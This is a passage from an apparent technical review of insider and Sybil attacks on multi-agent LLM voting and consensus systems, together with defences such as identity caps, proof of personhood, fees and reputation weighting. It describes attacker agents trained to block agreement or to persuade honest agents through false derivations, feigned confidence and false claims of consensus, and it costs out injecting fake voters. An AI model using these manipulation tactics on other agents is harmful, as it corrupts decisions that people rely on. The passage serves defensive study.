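*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller group and a stronger model. Three honest GPT-4o agents started at random positions from 0 to 20 on a line and had ten rounds to gather at one position. Their prompts made them stubborn, suggestible or neutral. A fourth agent, the attacker, either followed a prompt to prevent agreement or used a strategy learned in a simulation of the honest agents. For comparison, a neutral agent took the attacker's place. Sun and colleagues ran 50 episodes for each of ten personality mixes.

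| | No attacker | Prompted attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of episodes with agreement | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Average number of rounds | 4.32 | 4.56 | 4.91 |

Sun and colleagues measured only whether the honest agents agreed and how long they took. The attacker had no preferred position, so the results do not show that an attack can flip a group's decision.

Both attackers clearly reduced agreement, but the trained one's advantage was 13 of 500 episodes, which could be chance. Results also varied with the agents' personalities. With three suggestible agents, the prompted attacker reduced agreement from 0.96 to 0.72. With two stubborn agents and a neutral one, agreement rose from 0.82 to 0.92 with the prompted attacker and to 0.96 with the trained one. Fifty episodes are too few to tell whether that increase is real.

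The average may be longer entirely because more groups never agreed, rather than because the attackers slowed the groups that did. If each failed episode counts as ten rounds, the successful ones took about 4.0 rounds without an attacker, 3.7 with the prompted attacker and 3.9 with the trained one.

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, repeated the game with honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B and an attacker trained to write its own messages. Agreement fell from 45.8% to 14.0%. Simple attacks also reduced agreement, to 30.4% when the attacker declared random positions and to 24.4% when it always went to the end of the line farthest from the others.

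A filter from the same family as Anand and Pappas's raised agreement to 66.1% against random positions, but only to 23.3% against the trained attacker. The near-perfect results for this type of filter therefore don't extend to this attacker, although a filter also has far fewer positions to compare in a group of four than in a group of fifteen or more.

Filtering can itself prevent agreement. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts these methods to language-model agents by having each receiver judge how much confidence a message deserves, rather than relying on the sender's own claim of certainty. When Ju and colleagues tried this defence in the number game with no attacker, agreement fell from 45.8% to 25.1%. Under the trained attack, agreement was 13.7%, about the same as without the defence.

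### Why some attacks block and others steer

In debate experiments, attackers often get groups to give wrong answers, while in the agreement experiments they mostly keep the group from reaching any answer. Ju and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they tested both tasks with one attacker among three honest agents and used the same model for the honest agents. In the debate, the group answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro over three rounds, and the attacker argued for a wrong option that the experimenters had picked.

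The honest agents' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%, and in at least 68.5% of debates most of them ended up choosing the attacker's option. Only the honest agents' answers counted, so the whole loss came from persuasion. In the earlier result of Kraidia and colleagues, the single adversary's own vote could have caused much of the drop in accuracy. When Ju and colleagues reproduced that method without counting the adversary's vote, accuracy still fell by 12.5 percentage points.

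The number of attackers therefore can't explain the difference, since a single attacker could block agreement or steer it. Much of the difference comes from the goals that the experimenters gave the attackers. In the three agreement studies, they told or trained the attackers to prevent agreement, while in this debate they rewarded the attacker for a particular wrong answer.

The rules of each task also limited what an attacker could achieve. A debate that ends in a vote after a fixed number of rounds nearly always produces an answer, so an attacker can rarely block a decision. A number game can end without agreement, but no number is wrong, so the usual measures can't detect an attacker steering the group.

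When a question has a right answer, honest agents can check proposed answers, which should make them harder to mislead. But an attacker can still argue for a wrong one. The trained attacker in the debate learned to present false derivations, express confidence, and claim that the group had already agreed.

In a number game, by contrast, honest agents have no reason to resist an attacker who proposes 37 in every round. They may well all move to 37 just to finish. The agreement studies don't measure how often this works, but in earlier experiments with arbitrary conventions, a committed minority could change a group's choice. Steering may therefore be easy in these games, even though the published results mostly show blocking.

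Blocking agreement also seems to take less skill than steering a group away from a right answer. In Ju and colleagues' number game, an attacker that declared random positions had about half the effect of the trained attacker. In the debate, an untrained model reduced accuracy only from 68.9% to 61.0%, less than a fifth of the trained attacker's effect.

How much an attacker gains by blocking agreement depends on what happens when the group fails to decide. If nine reviewers must agree before a security fix goes out, an attacker who wants to keep the flaw only needs to prevent agreement. An attacker who wants a payment approved has to get the group to agree to it, unless payments go through automatically after a deadline, in which case blocking a decision is enough.

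The two attacks may also need different defences. Ju and colleagues trained the honest agents to keep the answers they would have given without an attacker, and accuracy under attack recovered to 68.8%. They did not retrain the attacker to overcome this defence. Training agents to keep their original answers would probably not help in the number game, where they must abandon their first positions to agree.

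### Whether the guarantees apply to language models

Chu argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to language-model agents at all. Classical protocols assume that participants behave deterministically and that others can verify what they do, but a language model can respond differently to the same input and its reasoning is hard to inspect. Chu adds that the protocols assume a fixed, known number of Byzantine members, while the number of compromised agents can grow during operation.

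The point about membership is sound, and injection is a direct example. The argument from randomness is overstated. An agreement protocol needs honest participants to follow its rules for sending and counting messages, and an ordinary program can do this for a model. The model produces a proposal once, and the program signs it, sends it and counts the replies. Random variation may change an agent's initial proposal, but it doesn't stop the protocol from reaching agreement. Anand and Pappas take a similar view of their own results. The theory guarantees that a working procedure exists, but agents prompted to agree may not find it.

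Chu also credits Jo and Park with a proof that language-model agents need new methods of verification. Jo and Park actually propose a system without a leader, in which some agents write answers and others score them. The system combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so a minority of dishonest scores can't move the result far. This method can handle varied answers, but it assumes that most agents in each role are honest. An attacker who can inject enough scoring agents can break that assumption.

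Agreement is also harder to reach when agents write their proposals in natural language. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that classical protocols require values to be identical byte for byte, and language models' proposals usually aren't. Such a protocol would treat "Accept once the tests pass" and "accept after successful testing" as different values. A designer can avoid this by offering a fixed list of options or by adding a program that judges whether two proposals mean the same thing, although an attacker might fool that program.

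Even a protocol that works perfectly can't guarantee that the agreed value is correct. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes agents that review a request to give an account write access to a live system. Every agent identifies itself correctly, follows the voting rules and replies on time. The request breaks a security rule, but enough agents overlook this to approve it. These agents don't count as faulty under the Byzantine bound, because they followed the protocol.

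He and Yu therefore propose adding separate limits on the number of honest agents that endorse the same invalid request and the number that fail to give usable support to a valid one. Suppose three of ten agents are Byzantine and approval takes seven votes. The Byzantine agents can get an invalid request approved if four of the seven honest agents make the same mistake, which is plausible when they run on the same model. To block a valid request, they need only one honest agent to hesitate, time out or reply in the wrong format.

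## Limiting how many identities one party can hold

An attacker who wants ten votes needs ten identities that the group accepts as separate members. If each party could hold only one, the attacker would have to recruit nine accomplices. Security researchers call a system *Sybil-resistant* if extra identities are hard to get or bring no extra influence.

### Douceur's result

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a large network of strangers' computers can, without outside help, limit how many identities one participant holds. His model separates *entities*, the participants, from *identities*, the names they use. An honest entity presents one identity, while a faulty one may present several. An identity can be a public cryptographic key. Only its owner has the matching private key, so nobody else can use the identity.

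The model's assumptions favor the defenders: every message arrives within a fixed time, and nobody can break the cryptography. Even so, a participant can learn about a newcomer only from a trusted authority, its own tests, or endorsements from participants it has already accepted.

Without an authority, a participant can ask newcomers to do something that one entity could not do for several identities at once. Douceur describes three such tests:

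- The newcomer must reply within a short time, which takes up its communication capacity.
- It must store a large amount of unique data and produce excerpts on request.
- It must solve a computational puzzle that takes long to solve but only a moment to check.

The tests have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ten times its resources can pass as ten participants. All newcomers also have to take the test at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker with one computer can solve one-minute puzzles one after another and register 1,440 identities in a day. A registry that tests storage can avoid this by requesting new excerpts indefinitely, but honest participants then have to give up most of their storage permanently.

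Having members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one party from holding many identities. If the group admits anyone that a fixed number of members vouch for, an attacker who controls that many members can admit unlimited others. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain several identities if honest members test newcomers at different times. For example, if there are thirty honest members and a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, the attacker can obtain three identities by passing a different ten members' tests under each name.

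Douceur concludes that such a system can resist the attack only if all participants have nearly equal resources, test all identities simultaneously, and require more vouchers than there are faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. Nearly equal resources are even less realistic for AI agents, because anyone can rent computing power by the hour. A puzzle would show how much computing power an owner is willing to buy, which is a poor measure of how many owners there are.

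The result rules out a guaranteed limit on identities among strangers who have no common authority. It doesn't affect an organisation that runs all its own agents, since the organisation is itself the authority. It also doesn't rule out measures that make extra identities harder to obtain.

Some systems also rely on an authority without acknowledging it. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the body that allocates those addresses. A proposed privacy feature for the addresses would have weakened the network's protection. A registry that allows one agent per web domain would have a similar problem, because domain sellers don't limit how many domains one customer can buy.

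### Authentication and uniqueness

Most security tools for agents provide *authentication*, which shows that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. Authentication is easy to mistake for *uniqueness*, which shows that two keys belong to different parties.

One example is the signed agent card in Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol through which agents from different developers find and contact one another. An agent card is a file that describes how to reach an agent, how to log in and which features it supports. *Card Signing*, a guide for users of the agent-building framework AG2, points out that a client reads the card before it has any reason to trust the agent. Someone who altered the card could send the client to a different server or remove the login requirement.

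A signature protects the card in three steps, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes in more technical terms:

1. The publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same contents always produce the same bytes.
2. It signs the result with the publisher's private key, and states which public key matches and where to find it.
3. The client fetches the public key, puts the card into the same standard form and checks the signature.

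The check fails if anyone has changed the card since the publisher signed it. But a valid signature doesn't show who the publisher is. An attacker can create a new pair of keys, post the public one on their own website and sign any card with the private one. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, therefore advises operators to decide which signers they accept, how they obtain the keys and what happens when someone revokes a key. Many cards may have no signature, since the protocol makes signing optional. In AG2's software, both signing and checking are off unless a developer turns them on.

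A list of accepted signers still doesn't show that each agent belongs to a different party. A hosting company on the list might sign ten cards for one customer, and all ten signatures would be genuine. Stronger authentication has the same limit. Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* specifies a test in which an agent proves that it holds its key at that moment. An optional extension also checks that the agent is authorized to act for a particular web domain. These checks could expose the silent substitution that Bappy and colleagues tested, but an attacker who owns ten domains could pass them under ten identities.

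Checking that each party has only one identity requires comparing identities, which can conflict with privacy. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body, criticises agent cards because an agent shows the same card everywhere, which lets others track it. The draft proposes cards that reveal only what each situation requires. But if an operator can't link two appearances of the same agent, it may also be unable to tell that two voters are the same party.

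### Approval by an administrator

The most direct way to limit identities is to have an administrator decide who joins. The administrator identifies each agent's owner and adds the agent to a list if that owner doesn't already have a vote. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that certification by a trusted authority was the remedy researchers cited most often. According to the survey's interpretation of Douceur, it is also the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely.

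According to the survey, Douceur doesn't explain how the authority would ensure that each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow in a large system. The authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

For nine reviewers inside a company, this may take an administrator an hour. In a marketplace with thousands of agents, honest owners could wait weeks, and small or unknown ones might never get approval. The check fails if the administrator approves ten applications that appear to come from ten firms, or if an intruder steals the administrator's account. Letting members invite others saves the administrator work but brings back the problem with vouching. If any two members can admit a third, an attacker who gets two agents past the administrator can use them to admit the other eight.

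### A cap on agents per principal

An operator can instead verify each agent's principal and limit how many agents that principal may enter in a vote. A cap well above the number of agents that honest principals normally enter mainly helps attackers. Suppose nine honest principals each enter one reviewer, and all nine reviewers vote correctly. An attacker needs ten verified principals to outvote them if the cap is one agent, but only four if the cap is three, because four principals can then enter twelve agents.

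Honest principals lose some votes under a strict cap. A company with separate security, performance and legal reviewers might reasonably want all three to take part. The operator could let them all join the discussion but give the company one vote. The group may lose little information by doing this if the three run on the same model.

A cap fails when one party can obtain several verified principals. An attacker might set up companies, pay other people to register, or use colleagues' accounts. The operator also has to decide what counts as one party. A large corporation may have dozens of subsidiaries, each legally a separate company, and a rule of one vote per company would give it dozens of votes without any deception.

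### Credentials that lead back to a person

Because companies are easy to create, some designs trace each agent to a human. Reid and colleagues suggest combining *proof of personhood*, which gives each person at most one root credential, with *principal binding*, which ties every agent to a person. A reputation system could then disregard ten endorsements that all lead back to one person, and a voting program could do the same with ten votes.

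An issuer first has to establish that an applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential. It can ask for a passport, a phone number or a credit card, although one person can have several phone numbers and cards. World ID, a commercial scheme, photographs people's irises, converts each image into a code and compares it with the codes of people already registered. Other schemes hold meetings in several places at the same time and give one token to each person who attends, since nobody can attend two. These meetings apply Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests to people instead of computers.

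CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to exclude automated visitors, do not limit how many identities one party can hold. Even if a puzzle excluded every machine, one person could solve it ten times and get ten accounts.

The voting program can reject duplicate votes without knowing who the voters are. The voter's software can supply a *zero-knowledge proof* that the voter holds a valid credential, which reveals nothing beyond that fact. The software also computes a tag from the credential and the name of the vote. If the same person casts two ballots in one vote, the tags match and the program rejects the second ballot. A person's tag differs from one vote to the next, so nobody can use it to follow them across votes. This resolves much of the conflict between uniqueness and the privacy that *Agent-SD-JWT* aims for.

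A credential can't show whose interests an agent serves. An attacker could steal ten credentials or pay ten people to lend theirs, and the voting program would count ten valid voters. People may be more willing to lend a credential if they expect it to be used only for a vote they don't care about.

### Privacy and exclusion

Critics object that personhood checks create large stores of identity documents or biometric data. A government could use them to track people, and if a thief copied them, victims couldn't replace an iris as they would a password. Supporters reply that the issuer can leave the original scan on the person's device, and that zero-knowledge proofs hide the person's identity during the vote. A system can also divide the authority among several servers so that no single server can reveal who is behind a pseudonym.

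These replies are strong for the vote itself but weaker for enrolment, because applicants still have to trust the issuer's staff, equipment and promises about what it stores.

The other main objection is that some people can't get a credential. Some have no passport, can't afford the required device or live far from an enrolment site. Biometric systems also mistake some new applicants for people who have already registered, and this happens more often as the register grows. Issuers can offer several ways to enrol, such as documents for some people and meetings for others. But one person can then get a credential from each issuer unless the issuers compare their records, which would reduce privacy.

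Operators can avoid part of the problem by asking for proof of personhood only where it is needed. A company can rely on staff accounts for its internal agents, and a public site can let unidentified agents contribute without giving them a vote. Neither option helps people who are affected by a public vote but have no credential.

### Fees, deposits and puzzles

A fee doesn't require anyone to know who owns an agent. If an identity costs *c* and the decision is worth *V* to the attacker, buying *m* identities to secure the result pays off when:

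*mc* < *V*

If identities cost $5 each, an attacker can outvote nine correct reviewers by buying ten identities for $50. If the vote decides whether to pay the attacker $1,000, the attack is profitable. Where registration is free, as it was on Moltbook, *c* is close to zero and almost any decision is worth attacking.

By this rule, a $100 fee should be enough to remove the profit. But the attacker can buy fewer votes and rely on some honest agents to make mistakes. The next table again uses nine honest agents that are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The wrong option already wins 2% of the time without an attack, so the expected gain counts only the increase in its chance of winning that comes from the added votes.

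| Injected votes | Chance of winning | Expected gain | Cost at $100 each | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | $242 | $400 | −$158 |
| 6 | 56% | $544 | $600 | −$56 |
| 8 | 87% | $846 | $800 | $46 |
| 10 | 100% | $980 | $1,000 | −$20 |

An attacker loses money with ten votes but makes a small profit with eight. The fee has to be about $106 to make the attack unprofitable with any number of votes. If the attacker can use the same identities in twenty such decisions, a one-time fee would have to be about twenty times as high. Charging for each vote avoids this, but honest owners then also pay every time they vote.

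Honest owners may be unwilling to pay the fee, because they may gain nothing from a correct decision, while an attacker stands to gain the whole $1,000. If the fee drives away four of the nine honest agents, an attacker needs only six votes to defeat the other five. A fee can therefore make an attack cheaper overall, even though each vote costs more.

Deposits are easier on honest owners because the operator eventually returns the money. An attacker loses the deposit only if the operator can prove misconduct. A wrong vote isn't proof, since honest agents make mistakes too, and an operator that confiscates deposits for wrong votes will also punish honest dissent. (In some systems the size of the deposit also determines the weight of the vote, so a rich attacker doesn't need extra identities.)

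Computational puzzles require owners to spend computing time on each new identity. In Douceur's version, the newcomer searches for a number that makes a hash function produce a binary result ending in a set number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the average work of finding an answer but doesn't increase the time needed to check it. Again, a puzzle hard enough to deter an attacker with rented servers may exclude honest owners with ordinary computers.

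### What rigging Chatbot Arena would cost

Researchers have estimated the cost of buying votes for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. The voters are people, but the attack is similar to one on a multi-agent system because one party can cast many votes under different accounts.

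An attacker who wants to promote one model has to recognise its answers before voting. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that this is easy. The researchers collected 50 answers to each test prompt from each of 22 models, then trained a simple program to tell the models apart by the words they used. With the best prompts, the program recognised most models more than 95% of the time.

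In simulated attacks on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes, raising the fifth-placed model to first place took 3,127 votes, while raising the lowest-ranked model by four places took 381, because low-ranked models had fewer genuine votes. Casting the 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts, since the site picks the two models at random and the target model rarely appears.

The researchers divide the cost into three parts:

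total cost = ⌈*N*/*k*⌉ × cost per account + *N* × cost per action + cost of the recognition program

*N* is the number of actions (prompts or votes), *k* is the number each account may perform, and the brackets mean rounding up. Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing. The total is then about $440, the cost of collecting the models' answers to 200 prompts at up to $2.20 each.

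Each defence changes one part of the formula. Requiring a login raises the cost per account, limiting activity lowers *k*, and a CAPTCHA adds a charge to every action. If each account costs $1 and can enter 100 prompts, the attacker needs 2,060 accounts to enter 206,000 prompts, which adds $2,060 to the cost of the attack.

The site could also reject votes on prompts that someone has used before. The attacker would then have to train a new recognition program for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. The total cost would be about $6,900 if the attacker needs a new prompt only for each of the 3,127 votes, and about $453,000 if every attempt needs one.

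These figures may be too high, because this attacker votes only when the target model appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested a more efficient strategy on a similar set of past votes. The site calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. An attacker who votes on any pair could improve a model's ranking with only hundreds of new votes.

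Chatbot Arena was never as exposed as the $440 estimate implies. When the first group of researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, the site already had bot protection, limits on activity and some detection of malicious users. By January 2025 it was adding logins and a CAPTCHA. Its operators knew of no attempt to rig the actual ranking, and both studies were simulations.

The researchers also tested detecting attackers by comparing their votes with those of ordinary users. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not those who copied the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking would expose the copiers, but it would also give everyone else less accurate information. The researchers accept that no defence would stop a rich attacker who hires many real people to vote.

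Small groups of agents lack Chatbot Arena's main protection, a large number of genuine votes. At $1 per account, an attacker could outvote nine correct reviewers with ten accounts, for $10.

### Waiting periods and a fixed electorate

An operator can require agents to have been members for a month before they vote. It can also fix the list of eligible voters before it announces the question. Either rule prevents an attacker who hears about a valuable decision from adding agents in time to vote on it.

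Honest newcomers also have to wait, which is a problem if the group needs a specialist for a particular question. The operator could let the specialist present evidence without voting, although the other agents might then ignore the only member that understands the subject.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. New identities start in a bottom tier with very little influence, and to move up they have to wait and make contributions that established members approve. According to the paper, agent identities cost almost nothing to create, so thousands of them in the bottom tier could together outweigh the established members, and a waiting period is only a weak barrier to a patient attacker. *Deliberative Curation* recommends adding other defences, such as limits on the rate of activity.

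A patient attacker registers agents early, leaves them idle and uses them when a suitable question comes up. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact question in advance. If a group regularly reviews security fixes, someone who sells software flaws can expect an opportunity sooner or later. Charging a regular renewal fee makes waiting more expensive. At $10 per agent per month, keeping ten agents ready for a year would cost $1,200, but honest owners would pay the same rate.

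### Fake clusters in trust networks

Another approach uses the links between members. An attacker can create any number of fake identities and link them to one another, but a link to an honest member requires that member to trust a fake identity. If such links are rare, the fake identities form a cluster with few connections to everyone else.

SybilGuard, a system from 2006, uses this pattern to decide whether to admit a newcomer. It works on a network in which each link represents an existing relationship between two people:

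1. Each member randomly pairs its incoming links with outgoing ones, so a path that arrives by one link always leaves by the same other link.
2. An existing member, acting as verifier, traces a path of fixed length from each of its own links.
3. The newcomer does the same.
4. The verifier accepts the newcomer if enough of their paths cross.

In a well-connected network, honest members' paths usually cross. Paths from the fake cluster can reach the honest members only through the few links between the two groups. Because of the fixed pairings, paths that enter by the same link follow the same route from there, which limits how many fake identities the verifier will accept.

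With *n* honest members, SybilGuard accepts at most roughly √*n* log *n* fakes per link. Its successor, SybilLimit, reduces this to roughly log *n*. SybilRank, a later system for social networks, starts from accounts the operator trusts and spreads trust outwards over short random paths. It puts accounts that receive little trust for their number of links at the bottom of a list for staff to inspect.

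These systems require little of honest members if a suitable network already exists. However, a new member with few links, or a genuine community that has little contact with the rest of the network, may look suspicious. The methods work best against large, dense clusters of fakes. Allowing several fakes per link would do little harm among a million users, but an attacker needs only ten to outvote nine honest reviewers.

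The main assumption is also doubtful for AI agents. Links between people can be hard to fake because trust takes time to develop, but an agent may accept a stranger as a contact after one message, as some did when Microsoft Research's attacker registered three official-sounding accounts. An operator would probably do better using relationships between the agents' principals, but strangers who use an open registry may have no such relationships.

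### Identity standards in 2026

Reid and colleagues add *behavioural detection* to proof of personhood and principal binding. Operators look for groups of accounts with similar registration details or behaviour, as online marketplaces do to find fake reviews. Reid and colleagues classify this as a recovery measure, to use when the other two have failed. They recommend that organisations whose agents deal with strangers treat unknown agents as untrusted and set rules for how much verification each kind of transaction requires.

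Most of the technical parts of an identity system already exist. Decentralised identifiers let an agent have an identity without a central registry, and verifiable credentials let an issuer sign claims about the agent that others can check. Web Bot Auth lets an agent identify itself to websites it visits. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents.

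As of August 2026, Reid and colleagues had found no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials and no reputation system in use that met their requirements for Sybil resistance. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central provider that stays in contact with everyone who might check it. Current systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which doesn't suit agents that run for months.

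Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections almost universal. The comparison works for authentication, but Let's Encrypt confirms only that an applicant controls a web domain, and it will issue certificates for ten domains with the same owner. Unless a similar service for agents also verified principals, it would make it easy to verify ten injected agents without revealing that they belong to one party.

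Without waiting for a global issuer, a group's operator can count only the votes of agents whose principals it has verified, and can collect those votes before any other agents join the discussion.

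## Weighting votes and detecting coordinated voters

An operator can admit every agent and count some votes for less, instead of limiting how many agents may vote. An agent's *vote weight* is how much its vote counts relative to another agent's. Weights protect against injection only if an attacker can't raise their total weight by creating more identities.

Suppose the weight depends on some resource, such as money or past work, and an identity with *x* units of it gets a weight of *w*(*x*). Splitting a holding into parts *y* and *z* brings no advantage if:

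*w*(*y*) + *w*(*z*) ≤ *w*(*y* + *z*)

### Principals, stakes and square roots

The table applies this test to a party with 100 units, which it can keep under one identity or spread over 100.

| Weight | One identity with 100 units | 100 identities with 1 unit each |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per identity | 1 | 100 |
| One vote per principal | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to the resource | 100 | 100 |
| Square root of the resource | 10 | 100 |
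| Square of the resource | 10,000 | 100 |

If each principal gets one vote, ten injected agents that share a principal get only one vote in total. When that vote is cast against nine honest agents that are each right 80% of the time, the wrong option wins outright 2% of the time and ties another 7%. Alternatively, the operator can give each of a principal's *k* agents a weight of 1/*k*, so a company whose three reviewers split two to one adds two-thirds of a vote to one side and one-third to the other. Both methods work only as well as the operator's checks on who the principals are.

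An operator who weights votes by stake (the money each voter deposits) doesn't need to know anyone's identity, because splitting a deposit among several accounts doesn't change its total weight. But a party with more than half the stake decides every majority vote. If the operator measures stake only at the moment of the vote, an attacker can borrow the money and return it afterwards.

Weighting votes by the square root of each deposit is meant to limit the influence of rich voters. Suppose nine honest agents have each deposited 100 units, so each has a weight of 10 and together they have 90. An attacker with a single identity needs more than 8,100 units to outvote them, compared with just over 900 under proportional weights. But an attacker who creates 91 identities with one unit each needs only 91 units. Compared with proportional weights, the rule therefore raises the cost of the attack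 ninefold for an attacker with one identity but cuts it to about a tenth for one who splits the deposit. A minimum deposit of 100 units would remove most of that saving but also exclude poorer voters.

Weighting votes by the square of a resource makes splitting it between identities unprofitable, but gives parties a reason to pool their resources and increases the advantage of the rich. Only proportional weights leave a party's total voting weight unchanged however it splits or merges its holdings. Weights that favour small holders reward splitting, so an operator who wants to use them has to verify the principals behind the voters.

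### Reputation: the EigenTrust algorithm

An attacker can buy stake, but a good reputation depends on how other members rate past dealings. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, presents an influential way to combine such ratings. It scores the computers in a file-sharing network so that others can avoid downloading from those that send fake files. A voting system could use the same scores as vote weights.

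The algorithm works as follows:

1. Each agent *i* subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with agent *j* from its satisfactory ones. The result is *s*ᵢⱼ.
2. It sets negative results to zero and divides each by the sum of all its results, so that its ratings *c*ᵢⱼ add up to 1.
3. A program gives every agent the same starting score. It then recalculates each score as the sum of the ratings that the agent receives, multiplied by the raters' own scores.
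4. It repeats the third step until the scores stop changing.

In symbols, the third step is:

*t*ⱼ ← Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ

The division in the second step gives every agent the same total to distribute, so an agent cannot gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.

If A has had three more good dealings than bad ones with B, and one more with C, A's ratings are 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. B has dealt only with A, so it gives A a rating of 1. C rates A and B equally, at 0.5. A's score after one step is 1 × 0.333 from B plus 0.5 × 0.333 from C, or 0.5.

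| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After one step | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| After two steps | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| Final scores | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.118 |

Now suppose C's owner adds a fourth agent, D, and C and D give their whole ratings to each other. At every step, A passes a quarter of its score to C, and none of it comes back. A and B end up with scores of zero, and C and D share the entire score.

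Kamvar and colleagues counter this by choosing a few members that they already trust, such as the network's designers. At each step, these members receive a fixed share *a* of the total score, and the ratings distribute the rest:

*t*ⱼ ← (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *ap*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is 1 divided by the number of pre-trusted members if *j* is one of them, and zero otherwise.

If A is pre-trusted and *a* is 0.2, C has 10.6% of the total score before D joins. Afterwards, C and D together have 38.5%. A and B can still outvote them if they vote together, but if B mistakenly votes with the attacker, the wrong option wins with 61.5% of the weight. Adding more identities beyond D doesn't help the attacker, because a closed group can only recirculate the score that outsiders give it. Each unit of score that enters the group is counted 1/*a* times on average, which is five times here. A larger *a* reduces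 the gain from splitting and makes the scores depend more on whom the operator picked.

In simulations of file sharing, the algorithm did much better than this small example suggests. When 40% of the members were malicious and rated one another highly, about 87% of downloads were fake without the algorithm and about 10% with it. Honest members' mistakes accounted for much of that 10%. However, Kamvar and colleagues assumed that the network calculated the scores correctly. In their design, several members calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a coordinated group of more than 40% of the members could corrupt the scores themselves. They note that an attacker could reach that share with a Sybil attack, and suggest making it harder to join.

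### Earning trust before an attack

Attackers can also earn trust scores by sending some genuine files. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 malicious members among 53 honest ones. The attack worked best when the malicious members sent genuine files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. In another simulation, some malicious members sent only genuine files and gave their entire rating to accomplices that sent only fake ones. The attacker then had to provide 400 genuine downloads to achieve about 5,000 fake ones, compared with more than 1,000 when every malicious member sent both kinds.

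In a vote, the accomplices would be injected agents that never do any useful work. The members with good records would look honest in every task and vote, and the only sign of the attack would be their high ratings of the accomplices.

The algorithm does not stop a member that sends one virus for every 99 genuine files. Kamvar and colleagues considered this tolerable because most people then used such networks to share music and films, where one bad file does little harm. One bad vote can do more harm in a voting system, because it may determine whether a payment is released.

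### Which reputation scores resist false identities

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a large class of reputation systems can't resist Sybil attacks. Traupman, in later work on reputation, summarises the result as showing that any *symmetric* system is vulnerable in theory. A system is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, so swapping the members' names would swap their scores.

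An attacker can defeat any such system by copying its pattern of ratings. Suppose nine honest agents have rated one another, and the attacker creates nine false agents that rate one another in the same pattern. A symmetric rule has to give each false agent the same score as the honest agent it copies, so one of the attacker's agents ties for the highest score. The ratings alone don't show which nine agents are genuine, just as ballots alone don't show whether a majority is honest or malicious.

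The operator can avoid this result by measuring every score from a fixed starting point that the attacker can't copy, such as EigenTrust's pre-trusted members. But a fixed starting point isn't enough by itself. In the example with C and D, C's score doubles from 10.6% to 21.4% when D joins. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trick against personalised PageRank, a close relative of EigenTrust. The attacker adds one identity and links it to the original in both directions.

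Cheng and Friedman also define two standards for a safe score. A score is *value Sybil-proof* if none of an attacker's identities can get a higher score than the attacker had with only one. It is *rank Sybil-proof* if none of those identities can overtake a member that the attacker couldn't overtake with only one.

One method that meets the value condition gives each link between members a capacity, which limits how much trust can flow through it. A member's score is the largest flow that can reach it from the starting point. If honest members' links to the attacker have a total capacity of 3, none of the attacker's identities can score more than 3.

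This isn't enough for a vote, because the method calculates each score separately. Ten identities behind the same links can each score 3, giving the attacker a total weight of 30. Stannat and colleagues therefore judge an attack by comparing the total score of all the attacker's identities with what the attacker earned through honest work. The flow method fails by that standard, because the total can grow without limit while the honest work stays the same.

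A voting program can fix this by calculating one flow to all the voters at once. The ten identities then share a capacity of 3, and adding more identities doesn't increase it. To raise that limit, the attacker has to persuade honest members to create more links, which may be easy when the members are AI agents.

Somebody has to choose the starting point, which makes it a kind of authority. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) examines the trade-offs in building a reputation system that resists Sybils, works for many purposes and requires no trusted party. It describes its system as "Sybil tolerant", a more modest aim than being Sybil-proof.

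### Ratings on public blockchains

ERC-8004 (Trustless Agents) is a standard for public registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, where owners can list agents and clients can rate them. A system could use these ratings to weight each agent's vote.

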